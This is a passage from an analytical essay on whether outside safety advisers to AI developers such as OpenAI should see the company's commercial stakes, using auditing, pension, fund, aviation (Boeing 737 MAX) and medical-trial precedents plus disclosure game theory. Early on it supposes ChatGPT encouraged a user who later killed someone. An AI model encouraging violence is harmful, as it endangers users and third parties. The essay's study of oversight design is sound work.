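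- A lawyer predicts the result of a suit only if a loss is "probable" or "remote". The agreement defines both words so narrowly that most seriously contested cases fall between them, and for those the lawyer makes no prediction.
- He mentions a possible claim that nobody has yet made or threatened only if managers identify it and ask him to.
- The same condition applies to obligations the company has taken on by contract, such as a promise to cover a customer's losses.

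He also covers only matters to which he has given substantial attention, so he is unlikely to mention a claim that managers never brought to him.

If OpenAI's lawyers wrote to its auditor about the Tumbler Ridge suits, they would probably only list the cases, describe what the families allege, and say that OpenAI intends to defend itself. Someone advising OpenAI on reporting users to the police could learn about as much from public court records.

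Suppose OpenAI's staff discover that ChatGPT encouraged another user who later killed someone, and the victim's family doesn't know. Nobody has threatened to sue, so the lawyers can mention the case only if OpenAI's managers put it on the list. The adviser would learn more from this case than from all the suits already filed, because it could reveal a failure that only the company knows about.

The agreement contains a partial safeguard. When appropriate, the lawyer confirms to the auditor his professional responsibility to advise the client about disclosing possible claims that no one has made yet. PCAOB's *AS 2505 ARM Amendment* treats this confirmation as part of the auditor's evidence that the company has reported the claims it should. But the lawyer gives this advice in private, and the auditor has to trust that the company took it. A safety adviser who got the same kind of letter would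 have a list of lawsuits but little idea which ones worried the company.

### How Olympus misled an auditor

The Japanese camera maker Olympus hid losses in its accounts for 13 years. Its chief executive, Michael Woodford, investigated the accounts himself and uncovered the $1.7 billion fraud in 2011. Part of it involved Gyrus, a British subsidiary, where a director had given the auditor misleading documents, according to Osborne Clarke's *Business crime* (2016).

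Britain's Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major financial crime, charged Gyrus with four counts under section 501 and Olympus with one, as it announced in *Gyrus Group Limited and Olympus Corporation* (2013). The companies admitted the facts but argued that the offence didn't apply to them. The courts agreed, because section 499's list of who must answer an auditor includes a company's officers, employees and British subsidiaries but not the company itself. The judges concluded that only those on the list could commit the offence of misleading an auditor.

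Prosecutors dropped the case in November 2015. They explained in *Gyrus Group Ltd and Olympus Corporation* (2015) that they couldn't try the individuals because Japan does not extradite its nationals. Japanese courts did convict Olympus and three directors, including the Gyrus director.

Gyrus's auditor had almost every right an outsider could want and still received false documents. A British company's director living in Britain would have been easier to prosecute, so the collapse of this case doesn't prove that section 501 is useless. But a 2021 ICAEW article found a striking absence of successful cases despite a run of accounting scandals. It blamed the light penalties, noting that shoplifting goods worth more than £200 carries a maximum sentence of seven years. It also said that the SEC regularly and successfully pursues managers who mislead auditors.

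Prosecutions are a poor measure of how well a duty works on honest people. If a director remembers an awkward contract while preparing his section 418 statement and sends it to the auditor, court records won't show it. The duty may well work on directors like him even if it fails against the director of Gyrus.

### Fund directors must ask

An auditor asks for information to check a company's accounts. The directors of an American mutual fund ask how much another company profits from the fund, which is closer to what a safety adviser would want to know.

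A mutual fund pools many people's savings and usually has no staff of its own. A management company sets it up, invests the money and charges a fee, and the fund's directors decide whether to approve that company's contract. The law calls the management company the fund's "investment adviser", but here it corresponds to the AI developer rather than the advisory board, because it has the conflict and must disclose it.

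Section 15(c) of the Investment Company Act requires a fund's directors to request and evaluate the information they reasonably need to judge the management company's contract, and requires the company to supply it. Congress added these duties in 1970. To keep a contract beyond its first two years, the fund must renew it at least annually, and a majority of the directors who are independent of the management company must vote for it at a meeting called for the purpose.

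The directors' lawyer usually sends the management company a long list of questions each year, typically covering its profit from the fund, what it charges other clients for similar work, and any side benefits. New directors can find questions on last year's list that they wouldn't have thought to ask, such as the one about side benefits, but the members of OpenAI's well-being council inherited no such list.

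Because directors have a duty to ask, they can't defend a bad decision by saying that nobody told them about the profits. In 2015 the SEC sanctioned a small management company, Commonwealth Capital Management, for giving a fund's board incomplete answers. It also sanctioned three former trustees of the fund, who had approved the contracts without getting everything they had asked for. The trustees paid only a few thousand dollars each, but the public penalty must have caught the attention of other boards.

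The management company has an incentive to be frank because disclosure gives it legal protection, much as it does for conflicted deals in Delaware. In *Jones v. Harris Associates* (2010), the Supreme Court held that judges should give considerable weight to a fee that well-informed, independent directors have approved, but should examine it more rigorously if the company withheld important information.

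Disclosure requirements have a mixed record. In 2011 Morgan Stanley's fund management arm paid more than $3.3 million to settle SEC charges over a fund that invested in Malaysia. For more than a decade, the fund's directors had renewed a contract with a Malaysian firm for advice that the SEC found the fund was not getting. The directors had to consider the contract every year, but they didn't have to check with anyone other than the company that was misinforming them.

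By the time of *Jones*, investors had been suing over fund fees for almost 40 years without winning at trial. That could be because directors were negotiating fair fees or because the legal test was too easy to pass, and the results of the suits don't show which.

### Employers must tell pension trustees without being asked

Many British employers have promised their workers a pension based on salary. Trustees hold the money in a separate scheme and depend on the employer to make up any shortfall. They therefore need to know if the employer is selling its best factory or borrowing heavily, but the employer may prefer not to tell them because they could respond by asking for more money.

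Regulation 6 of *The Occupational Pension Schemes (Scheme Administration) Regulations 1996* (1996) requires an employer to give trustees, on request, the information they or their professional advisers reasonably need to do their jobs. Former employers and the employer's auditor and actuary have the same duty. The current employer must also report an event within a month, without being asked, if there is reasonable cause to believe it will be of "material significance" to the work of the trustees or their advisers.

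Whether something is significant enough to report depends on the recipient's duties. A loan that hardly matters to a large employer's shareholders still has to be reported if it puts the employer's other lenders ahead of the pension scheme. Claiming to have seen no connection doesn't excuse a manager, because the regulation's test is whether there was reasonable cause to see one.

The one-month time limit is less helpful. It starts when an event occurs, and an employer could argue that a sale still under negotiation isn't yet an event. Trustees might then learn of the sale only after the buyer had taken over. A month would also be too slow for someone advising on a model that customers will have next week.

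Regulation 6 requires no signature and sets no penalty. Trustees can complain to the Pensions Regulator if they discover that they should have been told something, but by then they have usually learned it from another source. It is also hard for outsiders to judge how often employers comply, because an employer that stays silent is often the only one who knows there was anything to report.

The penalties are heavier for ignoring the regulator's own demands for information. Dominic Chappell bought the department store chain BHS for £1 in 2015, and it collapsed a year later, leaving a large deficit in its pension schemes. In 2018 a court convicted him of failing to give the regulator information it had demanded. His conviction is little guide to whether employers volunteer bad news to their trustees, because he had ignored direct orders from a public authority.

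| | Auditors (UK and US) | Fund directors (US) | Pension trustees (UK) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must speak | UK: officers, staff, holders of the books and British subsidiaries. US: officers, directors and people under their direction must not mislead | The management company | The employer; on request, also former employers and their auditors and actuaries |
| Trigger | The auditor's request, plus a yearly statement or letter | The vote on a new or renewed contract | A request, or a significant event |
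| What they must disclose | What the auditor thinks necessary (UK); what she needs to avoid being misled (US) | What directors reasonably need to judge the contract | What trustees and their advisers reasonably need |
| Who signs | UK directors approve a statement; US executives sign a letter | Section 15(c) names no signatory | Nobody |
| Penalty for silence | A small fine (UK); no clean audit opinion if managers refuse the letter (US) | SEC sanctions and closer scrutiny in court | None in the regulation itself |

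### What an unpaid council could not borrow

Auditors have much of their power because companies need them. *Companies Act 2006, Part 16* (2006) makes an annual audit compulsory, with exemptions for small companies and a few other kinds. If an auditor withholds her opinion until she sees a contract, managers can't publish their accounts without it. OpenAI, by contrast, could release a feature even if its well-being council withheld its advice until it saw a revenue forecast, and might prefer not to have the council's objection on record.

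A developer can't create criminal penalties by contract. Section 501 protects a company's auditor, and Rule 13b2-2 protects accountants who check financial statements filed with the SEC. If managers deceived a council member, she would have to look for a remedy in whatever agreement she had signed.

Auditors have a reason to persist because they can be penalised themselves. Section 507 of the Companies Act, reproduced by Better Regulation, makes it an offence for an auditor to knowingly or recklessly omit from her report the fact that she didn't get the information she needed. Few professors would join an unpaid council if they could be prosecuted for a badly worded report. Dropping an awkward auditor can also attract attention, because a departing auditor who makes a formal statement about leaving must send a copy to the audit authority, according to Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Companies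 Act 2006* (2006). A council member who resigns has no such body to notify, and a confidentiality clause may stop her from telling anyone else.

Pay and staff affect what an overseer can find out as much as legal status does. An audit firm can send a team to read hundreds of contracts, and fund directors can have a lawyer draft their questions. An unpaid expert with a few hours a month would struggle to use the auditor's right to information under section 499, even if Parliament gave it to her.

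Advisers can use some of these features without holding a statutory office. Any adviser can ask an executive to sign a letter, and a developer could promise in a contract to answer a yearly list of questions or to report significant events unprompted. The force of such a promise would still depend on what the adviser could do if the developer broke it.

The pension rules also help people who have no power over the employer. An actuary who advises the trustees can't make the employer do anything, but the employer must consider what information she needs, and the trustees must pass that information on to her. An evaluator working for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could get documents in a similar way if the committee asked for them on her behalf. The well-being council has no such body between it and the managers, so it would have to ask the managers about their own conflict.

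## How do medicine and aviation handle commercial pressure on safety advice?

Auditors and fund directors deal with money, so they are expected to ask about contracts. An AI developer's safety advisers have more in common with the people who judge whether a drug or an aircraft is safe, because money should not influence their answer. In medicine, some of these people are told about financial interests, while others work behind an *information barrier*, a rule that keeps certain facts from decision-makers to protect their decisions. In the best-known aviation case, the 737 MAX, Boeing stood to lose money if its regulator required more pilot training.

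### Boeing's promise to Southwest

The MAX was a new version of the 737 NG, which many airlines already flew. Boeing told customers that NG pilots could switch to it after a short computer course. Training them in flight simulators would have been expensive for the airlines and taken time, since there were few simulators. Even in January 2020, American Airlines had only one MAX simulator for the 4,200 pilots who flew its 737s.

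In December 2011 Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each 737 MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the MAX and the older 737 NG interchangeably, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing would also cover Southwest's extra training costs if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, required a simulator or more than 10 hours of training. In another passage, which AirInsight quotes, the $1 million is a minimum discount on each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Either way, Boeing's income from the sale depended on a safety decision that the FAA would not make for years.

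House investigators put the cost of a simulator requirement at nearly $400 million for Southwest alone. Their estimate appears to include 115 aircraft that Southwest had only an option to buy, and without those it would be about $280 million. Boeing had much more at stake, because it was making the same promise about training to other airlines. In July 2014, two years before the FAA decided, Boeing announced in a press release that NG pilots would not need a simulator course.

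The two managers who ran the MAX programme, Keith Leverkuhn and Michael Teal, told the investigators that they had not helped negotiate the Southwest contract and were largely unaware of it. If that is true, a rule requiring them to tell the FAA about every exposure they knew of would not have revealed the clause, and someone would have had to ask the sales department about it.

The pressure reached Boeing's technical staff anyway. Teal called avoiding simulator training a "design objective". Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, who dealt with the FAA on training, wrote in 2014 that the blame for losing the computer-only course would fall "squarely on my shoulders". After the FAA provisionally approved the course, Boeing gave his team an award. He later boasted to a colleague that he had saved the company "a sick amount" of money by talking airlines out of simulator training.

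### What the FAA knew

The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group decides how much training pilots at U.S. airlines need before they fly a new model. In May 2015, its Seattle office disagreed in writing with Boeing's plan to train pilots without simulators. The office listed six new systems that might require more training, and thought three of them were likely to need a simulator. It added that manufacturers commonly ask for minimal training because training costs their customers money.

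The group therefore knew roughly what Boeing's motive was. It isn't clear whether anyone had told the group about the Southwest clause. Southwest described the terms to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure in a July 2019 letter, after two MAX aircraft had crashed.

The memo's list of worrying systems did not include MCAS, the software that played a key role in both crashes. MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. In 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when it activated in a simulator, and he found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test, and no rule required it to.

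The training goal also influenced how Boeing described MCAS. Notes from a June 2013 meeting record a concern that presenting it as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA was among those who agreed to play down MCAS. The FAA relied on many such employees, and 39 percent of those who responded to a 2016 survey said they perceived undue pressure. AI developers' embedded evaluators would be better able to resist such pressure if an outside organisation employed and paid them.

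In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS and gave it much more power to move the aircraft. In August the training specialists provisionally approved computer training, which the FAA estimated pilots could finish in about two hours. The specialists didn't learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

Around November 2016, Forkner and another technical pilot discovered an important change to MCAS and concealed it from the training group, according to a Justice Department statement quoted in The Gate's *Boeing Charged With 737 Max Airplane Fraud Conspiracy*. The Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* explains that the change concerned the range of speeds at which the software could operate. The group removed all mention of MCAS from its final training report in July 2017.

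Boeing settled the criminal case in January 2021 and attributed the conduct to two former employees, Inside Defense reported. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had kept information from him too. But in a second settlement, the Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing accepted responsibility for deceiving the group. Prosecutors wrote in the agreement that the training decision had been based on "incomplete and inaccurate information about MCAS". The victims' families challenged the agreement, but the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, rejected their challenge.

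Under the 2025 agreement, Boeing must report any evidence that its staff have defrauded the FAA, another regulator or an airline. When the agreement ends, Boeing's chief executive and finance chief must certify that the company has met its disclosure obligations. A knowingly false certification could be a crime. The executives don't have to tell the FAA which contracts depend on its decisions.

### Motive and cause

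The Southwest clause is strong evidence that Boeing had a reason to want computer-based training, but much weaker evidence about what caused the crashes, which killed 346 people. Boeing was selling the MAX to everyone as an aircraft that needed little retraining, so it would have wanted the same decision without the clause.

The FAA's training decision mainly affected American airlines, but the aircraft that crashed belonged to Lion Air of Indonesia and Ethiopian Airlines. However, Boeing discouraged foreign airlines from setting stricter rules, and in June 2017 Forkner complained in a private message that Lion Air might want simulator training. A simulator course would not necessarily have saved either flight, because its designers would have needed to know what MCAS could do before they could teach pilots to handle its failure.

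Leverkuhn and Teal also argued that making the two aircraft feel alike was a safety measure, since a pilot might fly both on the same day. This aim is reasonable, but it would be a more convincing defence if Boeing had been open about how the aircraft differed.

The House committee's Democratic staff concluded in their report that the crashes had no single cause. They blamed faulty engineering assumptions, Boeing's secrecy and weak oversight by the FAA. They also thought that the goal of avoiding simulator training had undermined safety more than any other objective of the programme, partly because it discouraged Boeing from adding certain safety features. This finding is about the goal, and the clause was one of several reasons Boeing had for pursuing it.

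If the training specialists had seen the clause, they might have asked for every simulator test, or for a list of functions Boeing had decided not to emphasise. But they were already suspicious in 2015, and that did not lead them to MCAS. They could have read the whole Southwest contract without learning about the 10-second test. A duty to disclose that test result would probably have helped more, and the House investigators argued for one.

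### Jesse Gelsinger and the money around his trial

In September 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He was controlling a rare liver disorder with drugs and diet, and had volunteered for a study that was not expected to cure him. James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute, had founded a company called Genovo and held a large stake in it. Genovo provided about a fifth of the institute's budget in exchange for commercial rights to its discoveries. The university also owned shares in Genovo.

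American research on people generally needs approval from an ethics committee, called an institutional review board, which checks that the risks are reasonable and that participants understand them. Penn's 11-page consent form disclosed in one sentence that Wilson and the university had a financial interest in a successful outcome. A separate university committee had reviewed Wilson's ties to Genovo years earlier, although the university itself stood to gain from the company's success.

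A volunteer could not tell from that sentence how much money was involved. When another company bought Genovo in 2000, Wilson reportedly received shares worth about $13.5 million and the university shares worth $1.4 million. Wilson denied that money had influenced him, and no court found that it had.

The safety information was also incomplete. Federal investigators found that Gelsinger's ammonia level was above the trial's limit when he received the treatment, and that the consent form had left out the deaths of monkeys given a similar treatment. The government later alleged that the researchers had misrepresented earlier patients' side effects to regulators and the ethics committees. The university paid more than $500,000 to settle the case in 2005, without admitting wrongdoing.

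An ethics committee that knew the size of Wilson's stake might have insisted that someone else run the trial or check his reports. But the committee needed an accurate account of what had happened to the earlier patients to see that the trial should stop.

### Do ethics committees hear about the institution's stakes?

After Gelsinger's death, NHRPAC, a federal advisory committee on protecting research participants, urged the government to make rules on researchers' financial ties, even though much of the evidence on how often researchers had such ties was anecdotal. The committee pointed to several harmful incidents in which both the researchers' judgement and their financial ties looked questionable.

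Most of the binding rules concern investigators, the researchers who run the studies. An investigator with federal health funding must report significant financial interests to her institution. The institution must manage any conflict it finds, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Financial Conflict of Interest Rules and Biomedical Research* explains. In 2004 the threshold for a significant interest was generally $10,000, and the government later lowered it to $5,000.

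The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, requires a company that applies to sell a drug to disclose certain interests of the investigators who tested it, including any payment that depended on the result. This helps the FDA decide how far to trust the data. The disclosure comes too late for the ethics committee to use, because the company files the application after the trials have finished.

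An institution's own financial interests get weaker treatment than those of individuals. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC, 2001) covered only individuals in its first guidelines on conflicts of interest and left institutions for a second document, published in 2002. In 2004 the Department of Health and Human Services published guidance that covered both. It suggested that institutions report their financial relationships to a conflict of interest committee, which could pass information or findings to the ethics committee.

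The guidance is not binding, so whether an ethics committee hears about its institution's shares depends on the institution. Applied Clinical Trials' *Subject Protection is Goal of Draft Guidance on Conflicts of Interest* (2003) had already criticised the draft for setting no specific standards. In 2000, government inspectors reported that only about a quarter of the ethics committees they surveyed considered a study's financial arrangements with its sponsor.

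HHS explained that a committee told about a financial interest could have someone without one ask patients for consent, require independent monitoring, or decide what to tell participants about the money. It also suggested asking whether a conflicted institution was an appropriate place for the research. Another hospital can often run the trial instead, but an AI developer can't hand its release decisions to a competitor.

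Stanford, for example, divides this work between two committees. Its ethics committee asks about conflicts on its application form and sends the form to a conflict of interest committee if an investigator reports one. While that committee examines the money, the ethics committee continues to assess the risks to patients, according to Relias Media's *HHS guidance on financial conflicts puzzles some*. The conflict committee has sometimes reported back that a study was unsuitable for Stanford. Neither committee has to become expert in the other's subject, and the conflict committee still answers the financial question before the study starts.

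### Why drug companies can't see their own trial results early

In large drug trials, a *data monitoring committee* of outside doctors and statisticians often reviews the results as they accumulate. It can recommend stopping the trial if the drug is hurting people, or if it works so well that withholding it from the comparison group would be wrong. In most cases the committee only advises, and the sponsor, usually the drug's manufacturer, makes the final decision. But in its 2006 guidance, the FDA asks sponsors to tell the agency and the ethics committees about any recommendation that concerns patients' safety, which makes it risky to ignore one.

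Under the same guidance, the committee may see which treatment is doing better, but the sponsor and investigators generally should not until the trial ends. The sponsor and investigators can attend an open session to discuss matters like recruitment, then leave before the committee compares the treatments. The FDA prefers that a statistician independent of the sponsor prepare the comparison. The agency's 2024 draft revision keeps this basic separation.

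Orexigen, which made the weight-loss drug Contrave, showed in 2015 why the barrier is necessary. Its share price jumped after it published early results from a trial of about 8,900 people, which suggested that the drug cut heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by about 40 percent. Those results were based on only a quarter of the events the trial needed, and by the halfway point most of the apparent benefit had disappeared. The trial's leaders ended it early because publication had compromised it, so it never produced a reliable answer about the drug's effect on the heart.

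This barrier keeps safety data from the company, so it is a poor precedent for an AI developer that wants to do the reverse and withhold its contracts from safety advisers. A closer equivalent would be a rule that stopped OpenAI's sales staff from seeing an evaluator's unfinished results, so that they couldn't lobby her or change the test.

Monitoring committees don't normally receive the sponsor's sales forecasts either, and the FDA does not ask sponsors for them in its guidance. Committee members see the patients' results directly, so they can tell whether more people are dying on the new drug without knowing how much the company hoped to earn from it. Members must avoid serious financial conflicts of their own, although the sponsor usually pays them for their time.

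### The CONVINCE trial

A monitoring committee can protect a trial from biased decisions about its data, but the sponsor can still withdraw funding. The CONVINCE trial began in 1996 and compared a form of verapamil, a blood pressure drug, with older and cheaper treatments. It enrolled about 16,600 people at 661 centres in 15 countries. Its sponsor, which had merged into the drug company Pharmacia, closed the trial for commercial reasons at the end of 2000, two years early.

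By then, 729 participants had suffered a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular disease, split almost equally between the two groups. The trial's designers had planned for far more. The volunteers had taken risks to help find out whether verapamil was as good as the older drugs, but with so few cases the researchers could not establish that it was.

Bruce Psaty and Drummond Rennie criticised the decision in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2003, calling it a broken pact with researchers and patients. They argued that a company that recruits people for medical research still has duties to them if its business plan changes. Companies have limited budgets, and a rule that they must finish every trial might lead them to start fewer, but the patients in this trial had already taken part.

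The information barrier kept Pharmacia from seeing which treatment was ahead, so the company can't have stopped the trial to hide a bad result. But the barrier could not prevent Pharmacia from stopping the trial for reasons unrelated to the results.

If the ethics committees had known at the start that the sponsor might drop the trial when its commercial priorities changed, they could have asked it to set aside enough money to finish, or to warn volunteers that the trial might end early. An adviser to an AI company could similarly ask whether the funding for a promised safety study is secure. If OpenAI tells its well-being council that it will monitor the users of a new feature for a year, the council would want to know whether the monitoring budget depends on the feature's sales.

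### FDA advisory committees

When the FDA is unsure about a drug, it can ask a committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence in public and vote. The agency doesn't have to follow the vote. It screens the experts for conflicts of interest much more strictly than AI developers are known to screen their advisers.

Members of FDA advisory committees report their investments, jobs, grants and consulting work to the agency before a meeting, along with certain interests of their families and employers. A federal criminal law bars them from taking part in a matter that would affect those interests unless an exemption applies or the agency grants a waiver. Under guidance from 2008, the FDA generally doesn't grant a waiver to someone whose conflicting interests exceed $50,000. The agency publishes the waivers it grants.

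It is hard to tell how much the screening improves the votes. Peter Lurie and colleagues studied 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004, before the 2008 guidance, and found that at least one participant disclosed a conflict at 73 percent of them. Excluding the conflicted members would have made the votes less favourable to the drugs on average but would not have changed any outcome.

The members hear much less about the sponsor's finances. Their briefing documents cover the drug's benefits and risks but don't normally include a revenue forecast. They know the company wants approval, and by law the FDA judges safety and effectiveness, whatever the drug would earn. The FDA does pay attention to financial ties that might hide whose views the committee is hearing. At the start of the public comments, it encourages speakers to disclose any financial relationship with the sponsor, such as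 payment for their travel.

The committee can usually do without the forecast because it doesn't have to rely on the company's account of the drug. FDA staff analyse the trial data themselves and normally write their own briefing document. In November 2020, however, the agency gave the committee a document on aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, that FDA staff had written jointly with the company. Many outside scientists thought the document too favourable. But the committee also received a review by an FDA statistician who disagreed with the document's conclusions.

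Ten of the 11 voting members of the FDA's advisory committee rejected the main evidence that aducanumab worked, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, and three committee members resigned. A congressional investigation later found that Biogen had projected peak revenue of up to $18 billion a year. The members had voted against the company's case without that projection, and the statistician's analysis was surely more useful to them than the projection would have been.

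The screening also excluded one of aducanumab's best-informed critics. The neurologist David Knopman, one of the three who resigned, could not vote on the drug because he had worked on one of its trials. An AI developer that barred everyone with a past connection to it from its safety council might likewise lose people who would have opposed its plans.

### What decides between disclosure and a barrier

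Trial monitors and FDA committees can do without the sponsor's financial details because they have another way to get the evidence. An ethics committee gets most of what it knows about a study from the researchers who want to run it, so it has more reason to ask what they stand to gain. It can also change the study in response. The FAA's training specialists similarly depended on Boeing to tell them what MCAS could do.

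On this reasoning, OpenAI's well-being council has a stronger case for seeing the company's exposures than METR does when it runs its own tests, because the council relies on briefings. But an evaluator is not fully independent if the developer decides which version of the model she tests and for how long. If she asks for 20 days and gets five, she would want to know whether a customer's deadline is the reason, even if she can interpret her test results without seeing the contract.

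A developer could reasonably follow Stanford and have one group read the contracts while another judges the model. The first group would need the power to tell the second that a deadline had shortened the tests, or that the manager giving the briefing would lose his bonus if the release slipped. Without such a group, if the safety advisers couldn't see the contracts, only the managers who negotiated them would know about the conflict.

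## Does knowing the company's stakes improve advice or distort it?

Suppose OpenAI runs 12 safety tests on a new model and shows its outside advisers the results of nine. Someone may have run the other three tests incorrectly, or the model may have done badly on them at a time when OpenAI owed a customer a penalty for each week of delay. Knowing about the penalty gives advisers a reason to ask for the missing results. Otherwise, they may never notice that any are missing.

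Knowing about the penalty could also change how she reads the nine results she has. Economists have modelled how much a listener can learn from people with a motive to mislead, and psychologists have measured how far experts' judgments shift when the experts know what a client wants. This research mostly supports telling her about the penalty, though perhaps not straight away.

### How to read a company's silence

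In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when a decision-maker can get the whole truth from people trying to influence her. In their model, these people can withhold evidence but can't fake it, much as a manager might leave a bad result out of a briefing but hesitate to forge a good one.

Suppose a model's risk score can be anything from 0 (harmless) to 10 (catastrophic), and every score is equally likely. Managers know the score and want the board to think it is as low as possible. They can show the board the true score or stay silent.

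A board that ignores managers' motives will treat silence as uninformative and assume the average risk score, 5. Managers will therefore disclose scores below 5, which look better than the board's assumption, and hide scores above it. The hidden scores average 7.5, so the board underestimates a hidden risk by 2.5 points on average.

A board that knows what the managers want will realise that silence means a score above 5, and will assume the average of those scores, 7.5. But then managers with a score of 6 would rather show it than let the board assume 7.5. Only scores above 7.5 stay hidden, and their average is 8.75. The board raises its estimate again, and managers with a score of 8 reveal theirs. Each round halves the remaining distance to 10, until the board takes silence to mean the worst possible score. Managers then gain nothing by hiding any other score, so the board learns the truth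 without investigating.

This works only if the board is, in Milgrom and Roberts's words, "strategically sophisticated" and well informed about the relevant facts and the company's preferences. The board can learn those preferences from a contract, but it also has to know which results should exist. For example, the FAA's training specialists would have needed a list of the tests as well as the Southwest contract to learn that Boeing was withholding a simulator test of MCAS.

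Advisers can sometimes do without knowing the company's stakes if they hear from two parties who want sufficiently opposed outcomes, because each has a reason to reveal what the other conceals. Microsoft and OpenAI would have had such a reason when presenting to the panel that was to verify AGI. A safety committee normally hears only from the company, so it has to work out for itself what to doubt.

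Advisers often don't need to see a contract to know that an AI company wants to release its models. But sometimes the direction of the motive isn't obvious, as when OpenAI asks whether to report more users to the police while families are suing it over the old policy. The size of the motive matters too. Few managers would want the board to believe that a catastrophic model is harmless, because they would have to live with the catastrophe, but they might want the board to estimate the risk as a little lower than it is.

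Li and Liu (2022) model people with moderate motives of this kind in a preliminary draft, *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest*. Suppose the managers want the board's estimate to be 2 points below the true score, and the board reads silence as a 5. If the score is 8, they want the board to think it is 6, and silence gets them closer to that than the truth does. If the score is 9.5, they want the board to think it is 7.5, and the truth gets them closer. So they hide scores between 5 and 9 and disclose anything worse. If they wanted the estimate to be only half a point too low, they would hide only scores between 5 and 6. An adviser who knows how much the managers stand to gain therefore has some idea of how bad a hidden result could be.

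### When a known motive makes things worse

Li and Liu also allow for people who stay silent because they know nothing. Suppose there is an even chance that the managers never ran the test. When the managers stay silent, the board estimates the risk at 5 if it has no idea whether they want the risk to look 2 points lower or 2 points higher, and at 5.8 if it knows they want it to look lower.

If the managers are hiding a score, the board's errors are equally large whether or not it knows the motive, because the range of hidden scores has moved up along with the board's estimate. But if the managers didn't run the test, 5 was the best available guess, and the board has moved away from it out of suspicion. On balance, the board would have done slightly better without knowing the motive.

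In Li and Liu's model, disclosing a speaker's motive does harm if the motive is weak and the speaker is unlikely to know the facts, and helps otherwise. They also find that speakers prefer not to disclose their motives, so a board can't rely on managers to volunteer theirs.

This is a weak argument for keeping safety advisers uninformed. The harm in the example is less than a point, and it makes the board too cautious. The model treats overestimates and underestimates of risk as equally bad, which few people would accept for an AI system that might help someone attack a power grid. An adviser can also remove most of the problem by asking managers to state in writing whether they ran the test. If they don't report a result, she then knows whether they are hiding it or don't have one.

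*When mandatory disclosure hurts* (Li and Madarasz, 2008) poses a harder problem for disclosure by examining what happens when the listener can't check anything the speaker tells her. Many briefings are partly like this, for example when a manager assures a council that the team feels comfortable with the safeguards.

Suppose again that the managers know the risk score and want the board's estimate to be 2 points too low, but can now describe the risk only in words. A board that knows their motive will discount what they say, and they will understate the risk further to compensate. Almost all the detail is lost, and managers can credibly tell the board only whether the score is above or below 9. If they say "below 9", the board assumes 4.5, and if they say "above 9", it assumes 9.5. Managers with a score of exactly 9 want the board to assume 7, which is midway between those estimates, so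 they have no reason to prefer either statement. Any finer distinction would not be credible because managers would always pick the more flattering description.

Now suppose the board thinks the managers are equally likely to want the risk to look 2 points too high or 2 points too low. Managers who want it to look low will call any score under 7 "low", and those who want it to look high will use the word only for scores under 3. The board can't tell which motive the managers have, so it assumes a score of 2.9 when it hears "low" and 7.1 when it hears "high". Its estimates of the model's risk are more accurate than when it knew the motive, with a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of about 2.0 points instead of about 2.5.

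Li and Madarasz found that in many settings where the listener can't check the speaker's claims, both do better if the speaker's bias stays hidden. Their result differs from Milgrom and Roberts's mainly because Milgrom and Roberts assume the listener can check what she hears. If managers can only reveal or withhold genuine evidence, knowing their motive helps the listener interpret what they leave out. When they offer only claims she can't check, knowing their motive can make those claims less informative. Li and Liu show that even when managers can offer genuine evidence, knowing their motive may not help unless they are likely to have that evidence.

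OpenAI's well-being council depends on briefings, but this theory gives only a weak reason to withhold the company's contracts from it. The example applies only when the listener is unsure which way the speaker leans. The council's members already knew which way OpenAI leaned on adult mode, and hiding the revenue forecast would not have made them unsure. In Li and Madarasz's model, uncertainty about the size of a bias can also improve communication, chiefly by letting the more biased speaker be more precise, so there is still some argument for withholding the contracts. But a council that depends on briefings would gain more from seeing the test results than from knowing less about the money.

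### Experts who know which side hired them

These models assume that advisers who know a company's motive draw the right conclusions from it. Real advisers may instead begin to agree with the company.

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested this on 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who assess offenders for courts. The researchers trained them to use two common scoring systems, then hired them at $100 a file for what appeared to be a large legal case. A real lawyer met each expert for about 15 minutes. He told half of them he worked for the prosecution and the other half he worked for the defence. All the experts then scored the same offenders.

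Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher scores on the main test, a checklist of psychopathic traits, than those who thought they were working for the defence, by about three points on average, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. When the researchers compared every possible pairing of a prosecution expert with a defence expert, the prosecution expert scored the offender more than six points higher in 29 percent of pairings. Ordinary disagreement should produce such a gap less than 3 percent of the time. The difference was smaller on the other test, which leaves less room for interpretation.

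This experiment is better evidence than court records because it randomly assigned experts to sides. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* explains that studies of actual cases can't show what made the experts partial, because lawyers can shop for experts who already agree with them. But not every expert showed bias, as Murrie noted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

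The experiment concerns an adviser-side conflict, because the experts believed that one side was paying them. Nobody told them how much money their client had at stake. An adviser to OpenAI already knows that OpenAI appointed her, so most of this bias could exist before she sees any contracts. But the lawyer also gave each expert a pep talk, and the experiment can't separate the effect of hearing what the lawyer wanted from that of working for his side. If the talk caused the bias, a manager's speech about a $200 million penalty might have a similar effect.

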